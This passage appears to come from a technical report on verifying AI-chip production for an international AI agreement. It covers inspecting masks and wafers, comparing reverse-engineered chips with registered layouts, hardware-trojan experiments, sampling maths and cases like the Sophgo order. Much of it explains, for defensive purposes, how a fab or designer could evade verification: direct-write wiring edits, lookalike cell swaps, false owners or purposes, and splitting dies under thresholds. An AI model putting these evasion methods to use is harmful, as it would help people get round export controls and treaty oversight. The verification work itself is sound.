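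Even if the barcodes are false, the machines leave physical clues about the pattern. An electron beam draws the mask, and some of its electrons scatter into neighbouring shapes. In dense areas the writer therefore uses shorter shots. *Digital Twin for Secure Semiconductor Lifecycle Management* gives the relationship as

T = T₀ / (1 + 2αη)

where T is the shot time, T₀ the shot time at zero density, α the share of the area that the pattern covers, and η the strength of the scattering. If η is 0.5, raising the density from 30 to 40 per cent shortens the shots by about 7 per cent. Density affects etching too, since plasma works more slowly when it has more material to remove. The survey suggests using these signs to detect small malicious circuits, but a whole accelerator in place of a phone chip should be much easier to notice. They would help less if the fab chose a disguise of similar density.

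Inspectors could look at the pattern directly while wafers are still in production. *ML-enabled assured microelectronics manufacturing* (Jacob, Damoulakis and colleagues, 2021) is a patent on a way to detect swapped or added masks by comparing three-dimensional images built from the design file with images built from the fab's own measurements. *Secure Inspection And Marking Of Semiconductor Wafers For Trusted Manufacturing Thereof* (Leobandung, 2021), an IBM patent application, proposes inspecting and marking wafers after the fab has patterned a layer. Checking every layer of every wafer would be slow and extremely expensive, as *Secure fingerprinting of a trusted photomask* points out, so inspectors would have to choose a few at random. If they missed the substituted wafers, somebody would have to find the accelerator among the finished chips.

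### Falsified logs and printing without masks

A fab controls most of the machines that produce these records, and with government help it could falsify several logs so that they agree. Scher and Thiergart would supplement fab inspections with cameras, stock audits and employee interviews. The lithography machines could also sign each log entry and send a copy to a sealed recorder, so that the fab couldn't change its record of last month's exposures after learning what the memory makers had reported. The fab could still tamper with a machine before it made the entry.

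Some machines print without any mask. Multibeam's *Security Lithography*, from an American company that makes them, describes direct-write lithography, in which an electron beam draws the pattern straight onto the wafer. A mask count would miss these chips completely, but the method is very slow. Suppose the light-sensitive coating needs 30 microcoulombs of charge per square centimetre, the pattern covers 30 per cent of a 707-square-centimetre wafer, and the beam carries 100 nanoamps. One layer takes

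(30 × 10⁻⁶ × 707 × 0.3) / (100 × 10⁻⁹) = 63,630 seconds

or nearly 18 hours. Sixty layers take 44 days, and 250 wafers would keep the machine busy for 30 years. Machines with many beams are faster, but a large secret run would still need a roomful of them.

Small changes are a more realistic danger. A fab could use registered masks for most of the chip and an electron beam to add a few wires that connect idle multipliers. If the new wires cover 1 per cent of one layer, the same beam could write them on 250 wafers in about six days, not counting the time to move and align the wafers. The verifier should therefore list direct-write machines along with the mask store and ask what each machine is for.

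### Fabs that nobody declares

None of these checks works at a fab that inspectors don't know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements. Six include tracking chip production, but only three include inspecting fabs. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a secret fab can't make leading AI chips today, because it would have to be too large and complex, and they expect this to hold for the next few years. They also support halting production at any fab that inspectors can't track.

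They are less confident about an agreement that has to prevent violations that need less computing power. A simpler fab might be enough for such violations, and a government could hide it more easily. They argue that it would still be larger and easier to find than the secret data centres inspectors would be looking for by then.

Verification is easier for now because chip production is concentrated. *AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a set of treaty notes on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that most AI chips use versions of TSMC's 5-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants can run, and that one company, ASML, makes all EUV machines. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* recommends monitoring industrial construction for new fabs, and using satellite images and electricity data to confirm that closed fabs stay closed.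 A verifier that tracked only EUV machines would miss a fab that, like SMIC's, uses older immersion lithography machines. It would have to track those machines too, and many more of them are already in use.

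## Comparing sample chips with the registered layout

A fab that falsifies its logs still can't change the pattern in a chip that has left the building. Inspectors can take chips from a finished wafer, a packaging house or a data centre, open them in a laboratory and compare the silicon with the registered layout. To verify chip production, they mostly need to confirm that a die is broadly the registered design, which is much easier than finding a few altered gates. Finding altered gates requires near-perfect images of the whole chip, which researchers have obtained only for small chips made with older processes.

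### From a chip to a layout

Electrons don't travel far into solid material, as the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* explains, so an electron microscope sees only the surface. To map a whole chip, a laboratory has to remove its layers one at a time, which destroys it:

1. Technicians remove the package.
2. They photograph the exposed layer as thousands of small tiles, then etch or polish it away to expose the next.
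3. Software stitches the tiles into a map of each layer.
4. It traces the outlines of the wires and vias (the vertical connections between layers) and converts them into polygons.
5. It lines up the layers, writes them to a layout file and compares this with the registered one.

The layout recovered from a sample chip can contain errors. *Comparing Circuit Connectivity Between All-Metal GDS Layouts*, by Harris, Larson and colleagues at Sandia, a US national laboratory, describes how two neighbouring wires can merge in the images, a thin wire can break in two, and badly stitched tiles can shift part of a layer. They wrote the paper for a US intelligence research programme on checking chips with microscopes. Standard design tools handle such errors poorly because they are built to compare two nearly identical layouts. The tools also use transistors as landmarks, and a scan of the wiring alone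 contains none. Harris and colleagues therefore cut both layouts into small patches and align each patch separately. They follow every wire that enters a patch to see where it comes out, and count the missing and extra exits.

Other researchers had already tried to prove that a chip contained no changes at all. *Verification of Physical Chip Layouts Using GDSII Design Data* (2019) presents an algorithm that compares the original layout file with one recovered from the chip, and tests it on layers from a 40-nanometre process.

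A finished chip should be easier to compare with the registered layout than the mask data is, because the optical corrections on the masks largely disappear when the pattern is printed. The software still has to allow for rounded corners and for the dummy shapes that the foundry added. It also needs the merged layout if the chip contains licensed blocks whose layouts only the foundry holds.

### Four chips and forty changes

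The best public evidence on how well such comparisons work comes from *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023), which compared four real chips, each made with a different process, with their layout files. The team had the files because Moos had designed the chips during a PhD. They couldn't alter the finished chips, so Moos altered the files instead, and colleagues looked for the differences without knowing where they were (Ruhr University Bochum, *Detecting manipulations in microchips*).

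Each file contained ten changes to the standard cells that form the chip's gates. In four places, the file showed a filler cell, which only takes up space, where the chip had a working one. In the other six, it showed the wrong type of working cell.

The searchers milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip until they reached the transistors, leaving the wiring in place, and then photographed the transistor layer. Software stretched the images to fit the layout file and cut out every cell. It looked for vias, which appear as bright dots, where the file showed filler. It also compared each working cell with another of the same type.

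| Process | Cells | Area (mm²) | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.09 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.85 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.05 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.96 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The comparison found 37 of the 40 changes, and the software took only two to five hours per chip. Dirt caused 161 of the 517 false alarms. On the 28-nanometre chip, one speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells, so working in a clean room should help.

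The method examines only the chip's bottom layer, so it would miss changes to the wiring between cells if the fab left every cell in place. A verifier worried about idle multipliers would also need images of the wiring layers.

Puschner and colleagues published their images with simplified layout files, as *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, and provide software for searching them. The layout files contain only the outline of each cell and an anonymous label for its type. To protect design secrets, a laboratory could use such files to check a chip without receiving the registered polygons, although its own images would still reveal a good deal about the design.

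### Cells that look the same

The three misses were all on the 28-nanometre chip, and the team couldn't tell whether to blame blurry images or the cells themselves. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reanalysed the images to find out. They took up to 50 examples of each type of cell, lined them up and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them, which removed nearly all the noise. They then scored every pair of cells that had the same width but different functions:

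similarity = matching vias / all distinct vias in the two cells

A score of 1 means the two via patterns are identical. The 28-nanometre process had five identical pairs, the 90- and 40-nanometre processes had one each, and the 65-nanometre process had none, though its closest pair scored 0.97. Most of the identical pairs were cells with opposite functions, such as an inverter, which turns a 1 into a 0, and a buffer, which passes the signal on unchanged. A sharper image of the vias wouldn't help tell these cells apart.

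To show the danger, the researchers altered the layout of a small open-source processor but didn't manufacture it. They made the processor give every program full access to the system by swapping two cells in a 28-nanometre version, or three in a 65-nanometre one, without adding any wiring.

They also improved the search method. On the original test, their version found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that Puschner and colleagues had missed. It raised 91 false alarms on the 28-nanometre chip, down from 343 for replaced cells in the original test. But it raised more than 5,000 on the 65-nanometre chip, where it misclassified bright marks in the images as vias.

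Designers can avoid the problem by leaving out the lookalike cells, which adds little area. When Dorschel and colleagues barred the nine cell types in the five identical pairs from a 28-nanometre design, its area grew by 0.013 per cent. A fab could still insert one of the barred cells, but no cell in the registered design would look identical to it. Some microscope techniques can also reveal differences in the chemical treatment of the silicon, but using them on a whole die would be expensive.

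Most of these swaps would do little to help somebody hide an accelerator, since exchanging a few inverters doesn't turn a video processor into one. The identical pair in the 40-nanometre process is more worrying, because one cell holds a signal permanently at 1 and the other holds it at 0. A designer could register a chip with thousands of multipliers switched off by one such cell, and the fab could swap in the other to switch them on. The verifier's best defence is probably to count every multiplier in the layout when it classifies the chip, including any the designer says are switched off.

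### What X-rays can do

X-rays pass through a chip, so in principle they can map its layers without removing any. In the sharpest method, ptychography, a narrow beam scans overlapping spots on the chip while a detector records the pattern of scattered X-rays from each. A computer then calculates which structure would produce those patterns, and combining views from many angles gives a three-dimensional map.

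Capturing a full set of angles sometimes requires the beam to pass through the sample edge-on, which works only for a tiny piece. A variant called laminography keeps the chip whole by rotating it in a beam tilted 61 degrees from the perpendicular to its surface, according to USC Viterbi's *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits with a record 4nm* (2024). In 2019 researchers used it on 16-nanometre chips and made out details of about 19 nanometres. Physics World's *Researchers see inside integrated circuits at high resolution* reports that the equipment took just under a minute to image a square 5 micrometres wide. At that speed, imaging an Nvidia H100 die would take about 60 years.

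By 2024 the Swiss team had imaged a commercial 7-nanometre chip at a resolution of 4 nanometres. Collecting the data took 40 hours, though Physics Today (2024) reports that an upgrade to the synchrotron, the particle accelerator that supplies the X-rays, could in theory cut this to one hour. But at the rate the researchers achieved, 40 hours covers only about 130 cubic micrometres. If the H100's wiring is 10 micrometres thick, scanning all of it would take about 7,000 years even at one hour per 130 cubic micrometres. In *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*, Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that such methods are too slow for large-scale inspection, and hope to speed them up by using the regular, layered structure of chips.

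A verifier would also prefer not to depend on a synchrotron. In *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector for fast, lab-based nanoscale x-ray*, Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026) built a laboratory X-ray instrument around an electron microscope at NIST, the US standards institute. It mapped about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a 130-nanometre chip in just over ten hours, compared with about 240 hours using their previous detector. It could distinguish details of 75 to 80 nanometres, which was fine enough for that chip's wires but far too coarse for an accelerator's. The team first had to thin the chip to six layers of circuitry, so the test was not fully non-destructive. The synchrotron test in *BeST* (2026) used a 40-nanometre microcontroller that had also been thinned, from the back.

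Fonseca and colleagues put the resolution of commercial X-ray machines at 300 nanometres to 1 micrometre. That is too coarse to check gates, but it should be enough to count the dies and memory stacks inside a sealed package, which is useful when a designer has declared only one die. To check the circuits themselves, inspectors will probably have to keep destroying samples.

### A tampered chip or a different chip

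The electron-microscope tests used chips far less advanced than current accelerators. Most AI chips use versions of TSMC's 5-nanometre process, which is five generations after 28 nanometres. Over those generations, transistors changed from flat to raised. Advanced chips hold more than 100 million transistors per square millimetre, according to EPFL's *X-ray world record*. An H100 die has about 850 times the area that Puschner and colleagues imaged on their 28-nanometre chip.

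At the speed of that test, photographing one layer of an H100 would take one microscope about three and a half years, and the chip's finer features would need more detailed images. The 28-nanometre chip produced 245 false alarms per million cells. At that rate, a die with a billion cells would produce about 245,000, which would be unmanageable. Dorschel and colleagues also expect lookalike cells to become more common as processes shrink, although they had data from only one 28-nanometre process.

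More equipment would help. Baker and colleagues suggest stripping many copies of the chip, each to a different layer, and imaging all the layers at once. A laboratory could also use microscopes with many beams, since some mask-writing machines already have 260,000 beams. This would be expensive, but it might be worthwhile for a small circuit that a treaty requires, such as a security module, where one altered gate could defeat the circuit's purpose. The laboratory would have to scan only that part of the die.

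Inspectors can start with an infrared camera to confirm that a chip is broadly the registered design. Silicon is transparent to some infrared light, and the back of an accelerator's die usually faces the cooler, so they can remove the cooler and any lid and photograph the circuit through the back of the die. The picture is too blurred to show individual gates, but it can show the memory arrays and the repeated processing blocks. Software can blur the registered layout to the same degree and compare the two.

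They can then look closely at a few places. If the laboratory photographs 100 random windows, each 0.1 millimetres square, it will cover one square millimetre in total, which would take about 37 hours at the scanning speed of the 28-nanometre test. If an undeclared bank of multipliers takes up 5 per cent of the die, at least one window will almost certainly land on it, as with windows of mask data.

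The images don't have to be perfect. In the 28-nanometre test, software wrongly flagged about 0.02 per cent of the cells, whereas most of the cells in an unrelated design would be in the wrong place or of the wrong type. The verifier could investigate any window in which more than 1 per cent of the cells differed from the file, and chips made from the registered design would rarely come near that limit. It should judge each window separately, because an average over the die could hide a small area that was entirely wrong.

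This is also closer to what commercial laboratories already do. TechInsights had no layout file to compare against when it traced the 7-nanometre die in Huawei's accelerator to TSMC.

### Checking the declared performance

A match with the registered layout doesn't confirm the performance that the designer declared. Baker and colleagues describe an approximate and a precise way to check performance. For the approximate check, the verifier compares the new chip with chips whose performance it already knows. If the new chip has the same area and process as an H100 but is declared to be a tenth as fast, the designer needs to explain the difference.

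The precise check is to strip and scan the chip to count how many operations it can perform per clock cycle. Inspectors measure the clock speed separately, for example from the electromagnetic signals of a running chip. Together with the bit length, these figures give the chip's TPP. With a register, experts will already have counted the multipliers in the layout file, so the laboratory doesn't have to. The clock measurement is weaker evidence because it shows only the chip's speed that day, which the owner may be able to raise later.

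Baker and colleagues also consider checking a layout by rerunning the software that produced it from the circuit description. But the software may not give the same result twice, and running it on a modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores.

### How many chips to examine

Baker's sampling formula can be turned round to show what a given number of samples achieves. If a fraction f of the chips don't match the register and inspectors pick k at random, the probability of picking at least one mismatch is

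1 − (1 − f)^k

Each pick has a probability of 1 − f of being a matching chip, so (1 − f)^k is the chance that all of them are. With f = 1 per cent and k = 300:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.049 = 0.951

If a small fraction f of the chips is bad, inspectors need to sample roughly 3/f chips to have about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one bad chip. That is about 3,000 samples if one chip in a thousand is bad. The size of the total output hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample.

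Inspectors' mistakes do only modest harm. If they recognise 80 per cent of the bad chips they pick, the effective fraction of bad chips is 0.8 per cent and the chance of detection falls to 91 per cent. If they also wrongly suspect one good chip in a hundred, 300 samples will produce about three false alarms, which they can settle with an electron microscope.

Aarne and Petrie make a similar calculation for the security processors in their proposal, but they mislabel the formula. They suggest testing one finished device in a thousand. For n compromised devices and a sampling rate p, a footnote gives the probability that none is sampled as 1 − (1 − p)^n. That is actually the probability that at least one is sampled. For 1,000 compromised devices:

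chance that all escape = 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 37 per cent

chance that at least one is sampled = 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63 per cent

They correctly describe the 63 per cent as the chance of getting caught, so the slip doesn't affect their conclusion. But they also suggest limiting the most expensive imaging to a random subset of the sample. If that subset were one device in ten, and only that imaging could expose the change, the chance of catching it would fall to about 10 per cent.

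It is hard to avoid limiting how many chips are examined in detail. In *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026) write that detailed physical examination takes days to weeks per device. They propose first measuring the power that microcontrollers use during a standard task, then sending only the unusual ones to a laboratory. For a chip register, infrared photographs could be the quick first check. Scanning 100 windows on each of 300 dies would take one microscope about 15 months, so inspectors might photograph all 300 in infrared and scan only ten.

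Inspectors are also more likely to find hidden large chips if they sample wafers rather than dies. Suppose a fab starts 30,000 wafers in a month, all declared as phone processors with 600 dies each, but 250 of them secretly carry accelerators with 60 dies each. If inspectors pick 300 random wafers and check one die on each, they have a 92 per cent chance of finding an accelerator. If they pick 300 random dies from the month's total output, the chance is only 22 per cent, because an accelerator wafer has a tenth as many dies as a phone processor wafer.

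In either case, the inspectors have to draw their sample from everything the fab makes. If the fab can keep its secret wafers out of the pool, f is zero and no sample is large enough to find them. Sampling also can't detect extra copies of a registered chip, since they match the layout. To catch those, inspectors have to rely on the wafer and memory accounts.

### One chip for each mask set

Every die printed from the same place on the same masks gets the same pattern, so a change to the layout file or the masks appears in every chip made with them. Within that mask set, f is 100 per cent, and one sample is enough if the laboratory recognises the difference. The number of samples needed then depends on the number of mask sets, not the number of chips. At 1,300 designs a year, the verifier might need to open a few thousand chips, even if the fabs made hundreds of millions.

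Inspectors would need more than one sample chip per design. A popular chip may have duplicate mask sets, and each set needs its own sample, as does each revision of the wiring masks. A mask for a small chip holds several copies of the die, and one could differ from the others, so inspectors should check every die from a single exposure at least roughly.

Inspectors could use chips that failed the fab's tests as samples, so the fab wouldn't have to give up any good ones. Most of these rejects have a small local defect and otherwise carry the full pattern. The U.S. Copyright Office similarly accepts defective chips when it registers a layout. Inspectors should choose the rejects themselves, soon after the first wafers are finished, while the verifier can still stop the order.

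One chip from each declared mask set would show whether production had started with the right design. The verifier would still need random samples from later wafers, because the fab could use a secret mask set with the same barcodes as a registered one, or use an electron beam to add wires to only some wafers. A single sample would reveal neither if it came from an unaltered wafer made with the genuine masks.

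## Whether relabelled or split designs could evade registration

A designer could try to get an accelerator past the register by relabelling it, which means registering the real layout with a false owner, purpose or performance. The designer could also split the chip, or the work of making it, into parts that each look harmless. In both cases the masks and chips would match the registered layouts, so inspectors who compared them would find no discrepancy.

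| Evasion | Check that should expose it | Check that would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| False owner | Asking the owner to show the chips | Analysis of the layout |
| False purpose | Counting the multipliers in the layout | Ownership checks |
| Hidden capability | Counting idle multipliers and estimating the top clock speed | Speed test of a finished chip |
| Revision of an approved design | Recalculating the whole chip's performance | Review of the changed polygons alone |
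| Several dies in one package | Packaging records | Any limit that applies to single dies |
| Wiring added at a second fab | An entry that covers every layer | Inspection of the first fab alone |
| Several designs on one wafer | A separate entry for each design on the mask | Wafer counts |

### A false owner

A company that can't order a chip in its own name can get another company to order it. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* says Chinese companies have evaded US controls through shell companies and intermediary design firms. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule for foundries in 2025, and in a related rule around the same time it added 16 organisations to the Entity List, 14 under China and two under Singapore.

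A shell company with no staff is fairly easy to spot, but a front can also be a real business. Clarke reports in *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find* that Sophgo began in 2020 as a spin-off from Bitmain. Sophgo says it has more than ten research sites in China and operations in Singapore and the United States. The US vetting form's questions about missing websites and foreign phone numbers would probably have turned up little. TechSpot argues that TSMC should have been suspicious anyway, because a complex and expensive AI chiplet was an odd order for a small company known mostly for its links to mining hardware. That is easier to see in hindsight, since many AI chip designers are small.

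Layout analysis doesn't help detect a customer that is ordering chips for someone else, because every technical statement in the declaration may be true. According to BIS, the November 2026 rule requires foundries to check customers for direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. But an independent company paid to place the order could pass an ownership check.

A register would allow a test that TSMC had no reason to run, which is to ask the registered owner to show the chips. Taiwan News reports an estimate by Lennart Heim that TSMC made as many as 3 million chips matching Sophgo's design. If Sophgo had registered that design, the verifier could have picked 50 chips by their identifiers and asked to see them, or proof of who had bought them. Suppose Huawei had received only a tenth of the chips. The chance of picking at least one that Sophgo couldn't account for would still have been

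1 − 0.9⁵⁰ = 99.5 per cent

The owner should have to account for unpackaged dies as well as finished products. In August 2026 the House Select Committee on China warned that an ambiguity in US rules might let foundries ship unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without the required checks. The committee said Huawei obtained millions of Ascend dies this way through Sophgo in 2023 and 2024. Sophgo denies any dealings with Huawei.

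### Would layout matching have exposed the Sophgo order?

A layout doesn't show who owns it, but it may resemble one that the foundry has already made for another customer. TSMC made Huawei's original Ascend 910 until September 2020, so it presumably still had the design file when Sophgo's order arrived.

Press accounts, both citing Reuters, differ on which Huawei chip Sophgo's design resembled. Shilov, in *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*, writes that it closely resembled the original Ascend 910. Clarke writes that it matched the die found in the later 910B. The difference matters because TSMC had the 910 design on file but had no reason to have the 910B design, at least under Huawei's name.

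Photographs of the two dies suggest that Huawei changed a great deal between them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*, the original compute die measured 14.6 by 31.25 millimetres and had 32 AI cores in four clusters. The 910B's die measures 21.32 by 31.22 millimetres, making it 46 per cent larger in area, and appears to have 25 cores of a newer type. The article attributes this die to the Chinese foundry SMIC because it was written before TechInsights discovered that TSMC had made some 910B dies. If the photograph does show a SMIC die, the TSMC version may have had somewhat different dimensions.

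Whether software would have noticed a resemblance depends on what it compared.

| What the software compares | Redesign that would defeat it | Likely result for the Sophgo die |
|---|---|---|
| Exact shapes | Rerunning the layout tools | No match |
| Individual blocks | Laying out the owner's own blocks again | A match only if Huawei had reused some |
| The recovered circuit | Rewriting much of the RTL | A partial match |
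| The instructions the chip obeys | Changing the instruction codes and the software that uses them | Probably a match |

Exact matching won't catch anyone who is trying to avoid it, because layout tools produce a different arrangement whenever an engineer changes a setting, such as how tightly to pack the gates or what clock speed to aim for. In *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries*, Trippel, Shin and colleagues (2019) analysed more than 60 layouts of three circuits to study how well a layout resists tampering by a foundry. Their test set also shows how easily one circuit can have many layouts. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) suggests deliberately producing several layouts of the same security circuit, so that one weakness doesn't affect them all.

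Comparing individual blocks would be more useful. Suppose the old design contains 200 different blocks and the new one 250, and they have 30 in common. A simple measure of their similarity is

blocks in common / all different blocks = 30 / (200 + 250 − 30) = 7 per cent

That isn't alarming if all 30 are licensed blocks that anyone can buy. But if five of them are Huawei's own, Sophgo would have to explain how it got them. The software should therefore set aside registered third-party blocks and look for matches among private ones. This would fail if Huawei had laid out its blocks again, as it would have to if the new chip used a sufficiently different process.

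To recognise a design despite a new layout, the software has to recover the circuit and compare how its gates connect. Memory sizes, data path widths and the structure of the control logic often survive a new layout, and even a move to another foundry. Huawei's new cores would probably have weakened the match, but Tom's Hardware expects them to run code written for the old ones, which would require them to decode the same instructions. A verifier could simulate Sophgo's circuit running a few lines of Ascend code, and a correct result would be hard to explain innocently. Huawei could have avoided this by changing the instruction codes and adapting its software, which is more work than rerunning a layout tool but well within a large company's ability.

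TSMC's engineers might also have recognised the chip. In October 2024, *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* (Tom's Hardware) reported that TSMC had refused Huawei's attempt to order the 910B through a proxy. The article argued that nobody could pass off such a complex design as an intermediary's own. An update to the article cites a Reuters report that TSMC notified the US government only after TechInsights' finding. The refusal is therefore weak evidence that a foundry would spot such an order without help, and Shilov conceded a few days later that proxies work.

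Matching against TSMC's old files might therefore not have worked. A treaty register would allow better comparisons because it would also hold Huawei's current designs from Chinese foundries. If Huawei had ordered the same chip from TSMC and SMIC, the layouts would differ, but the circuits should be very similar. False alarms look manageable. Comparing 1,300 new designs a year with 5,000 older ones means checking 6.5 million pairs. If the software wrongly flags one pair in 100,000, experts would have to review 65 false alarms a year.

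But TSMC could have seen that the order was a problem without knowing about Huawei. At 91 million transistors per square millimetre, a 666-square-millimetre die has an approximated transistor count of about 61 billion, twice today's limit of 30 billion. Huawei's 910B performs about 320 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, which gives a TPP of 5,120. Counting the multipliers would have shown that this was a powerful AI chip, and Sophgo was openly a Chinese company. Red Flag 19, which BIS published in October 2023, would not have covered the bare die, because it applied only to products with HBM.

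### A false purpose

A designer could register an accelerator truthfully in every respect except its purpose, calling it a network processor or a video chip. Ownership checks would miss this, since the company and its customers may be real. Layout analysis should catch it if the verifier ignores the label and looks at how much arithmetic the chip can do. The presence of multipliers isn't enough to identify an accelerator, because video processors and the chips in mobile-phone masts also contain many. A TPP of several thousand would put the chip in the register's AI category whatever its designer called it.

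A false declared purpose is harder to detect when a chip has several real uses. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card has a TPP of about 5,300, so three of them roughly equal an H100 by that measure. A buyer could put thousands in a data centre, although the cards lack fast direct links to each other and so are poorly suited to training large models. Even then, the declaration that the chip was for gaming might have been honest at tape-out.

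The verifier would also need information about how chips are used later. The November 2026 rule on data centres is a precedent. Morrison Foerster explain that it covers chips that move from a permitted use to a restricted one after export, even if their current holder took no part in the original sale. A treaty could similarly require a fresh declaration when anyone installs more than a certain amount of computing power in one place, since tracking every gaming card from the shop would be hopeless.

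### Hidden capability

A chip may be able to do much more than declared if its maker has switched off some blocks or limited the clock. Makers often do this for ordinary reasons, such as selling dies with defects. The verifier needs to know whether anyone can reverse these changes.

Software limits on a chip's performance are the weakest. In 2021 Nvidia limited how fast its RTX 3060 gaming card could mine cryptocurrency, then accidentally released a driver that removed the limit. A fuse that the maker blows during testing is much harder to reverse, but the maker can leave it intact on some chips. Inspectors could find every fuse blown in the declared batch while another batch with the same layout ran at full speed.

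Blocks left idle by missing wires are safer still. A laboratory can add wires to a finished chip with a focused ion beam, but Petrie notes that the smallest features on processes below about 7 nanometres are too fine for most such tools. The laboratory would also have to repeat the edits on every chip, so anyone who wanted to activate idle blocks in large numbers would need new masks.

Testing a finished chip would miss all of this, and might even support the false declaration, because the chip would run slowly during the test. The verifier should therefore count every multiplier in the layout, connected or not, and reduce the total only for blocks that the maker has permanently disabled. Inspectors would have to sample every batch to confirm that the fuses had disabled those blocks.

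The clock speed is more open to dispute. Suppose the designer of a chip with a true TPP of 3,146 declares half the real speed, and the verifier accepts this. Each chip would have an undeclared TPP of 1,573. A million such chips would have an undeclared TPP of 1.57 billion, as much as about 100,000 H100s, without using any extra silicon. Classifying the chip at the highest speed the timing analysis allows removes most of the benefit of understating the speed.

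### Small revisions of an approved design

After approving a design, the verifier will often see it again with a few changed layers. The number of changes is a poor guide to their importance. Suppose the original chip has 64 blocks of multipliers but its wiring connects only 16. A revision could change four of its 60 masks, connect the other 48 blocks and quadruple the chip's TPP. A reviewer who saw only the changed polygons might notice the new wires but miss their effect on TPP.

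Counting idle blocks at the first registration handles this case. New wiring can't add transistors, so any new multipliers would have to be built from transistors already on the chip. If the original entry gives the TPP with all 64 blocks running, a revision that changes only wiring can hardly exceed that figure, and the verifier can approve the revision quickly.

Spare transistors are an exception. Designers scatter unused gates across a chip so that they can fix faults later by changing only the wiring, and a large area of such gates could be wired into almost any circuit. An H100 has about 270,000 multiply-accumulate units for 16-bit numbers, and at 1,000 gates each they would take only about 1.1 billion of its 80 billion transistors. Spare gates in the gaps between other circuits would still make a poor accelerator, because multipliers also need memory and wires to supply them with data.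 The verifier should worry more about a large unused area beside a memory interface.

Revisions that change a transistor layer need a fuller review, in which the software should recalculate TPP for the whole chip. Trippel and colleagues explain that anyone adding circuits to a finished layout without enlarging the chip has to find open space or make some by moving existing circuits. Moving circuits is very difficult because it can upset the chip's timing or break the foundry's rules. These obstacles hamper the designer less than a rogue foundry, because the designer has the original files and can take months.

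A designer could also spread a large change over several small revisions. Reviewers should compare each revision with the last version they examined in full, as well as with the previous one. The 2025 US rule treats what companies say in their applications for approved status as a continuing statement of fact, and obliges them to report any material change promptly. A register could similarly require the designer to confirm with every revision that the rest of the old declaration is still true.

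### One processor in several dies

Suppose a designer divides an H100-sized processor, with 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, into four equal dies. The dies need extra circuitry to communicate, so assume that this adds 10 per cent to both the transistors and the area. Counting from the layout files gives

transistors per die = 80 billion × 1.1 / 4 = 22 billion

transistors per package = 4 × 22 billion = 88 billion

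The US approximation, again assuming 140 million transistors per square millimetre, gives

area per die = 814 × 1.1 / 4 = 224 square millimetres

approximated count per die = 224 × 140 million = 31.3 billion

| Method | One die | Package of four | Result against a 30-billion limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count from the layout file | 22 billion | 88 billion | Only the package exceeds it |
| Approximation from area | 31.3 billion | 125 billion | Both exceed it |

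If the limit applied to single dies, all four pieces of a very powerful accelerator would fall below it by an accurate count. The approximation would put them above the limit, but only because it overestimates. With five pieces instead of four, even the approximation would be below the limit, at about 25 billion each. Counting the whole package puts the accelerator over the limit in every case, which is why the US limit applies to the total in the final package.

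The performance density threshold is harder to evade by splitting a chip, because TPP and area fall together. The undivided processor has a TPP of about 15,800 and a density of 19.4. Each quarter has a TPP of 3,950 and a density of 17.6, which is slightly lower because of the extra circuitry. That is still about three times the US threshold of 5.92, but the threshold applies only to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600. Ten equal pieces would have a TPP of 1,580 each and would all pass if the verifier looked at them separately.

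Even a package is a somewhat arbitrary unit, because a designer can link several packages on one circuit board. The US government has had the same problem with data centres. Its new TPP threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that share work over a network, according to Morrison Foerster. For a treaty that limits total computing power, it would be simplest to add up the TPP of every registered chip, including small ones. Splitting a design would then gain the designer nothing, as long as the designer registers all the pieces and the verifier calculates their TPP correctly.

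### Parts from different companies or foundries

Four companies could each register one piece of the accelerator and describe it as an independent product. If they also used different foundries, neither the companies' declarations nor any one foundry's records would describe the whole chip.

The verifier can't treat a package as suspicious just because its dies come from different fabs. AMD's 2019 server processors combined compute dies from TSMC with a communication die from GlobalFoundries. Huawei's original Ascend 910 package held a compute die, a separate communication die, four HBM stacks and two blank dies, according to Tom's Hardware. The compute die had five interfaces for connecting to other parts.

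Layout matching would work fairly well here. If the four pieces are identical and come from one foundry, the register will contain nearly the same layout under four names. If they come from different foundries, the software has to compare the recovered circuits instead. The designer could make the pieces different, such as by putting the multipliers on one die and most of the memory on another. But a die full of multipliers with very little memory would look odd on its own, and the verifier could ask what it connects to.

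The US transistor count covers only logic made at about 16 nanometres or below or with non-planar transistors, so a designer could reduce the total by moving the communication circuits to a 28-nanometre die. The loophole is fairly small, since the arithmetic circuits would still need an advanced process to be competitive. TSMC restrictions described in The Straits Times narrow it further by barring affected Chinese customers from advanced packaging. A register could close the loophole by listing every die in the package, whatever its process.

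### Unfinished and shared wafers

One fab can make a chip's transistors and lowest wiring layers, and another can add the upper wiring. Hardware-security researchers developed this method, called split manufacturing, to stop the first fab from learning or altering the whole design. A company could use it to keep inspectors at the first fab from seeing how the chip's blocks connect.

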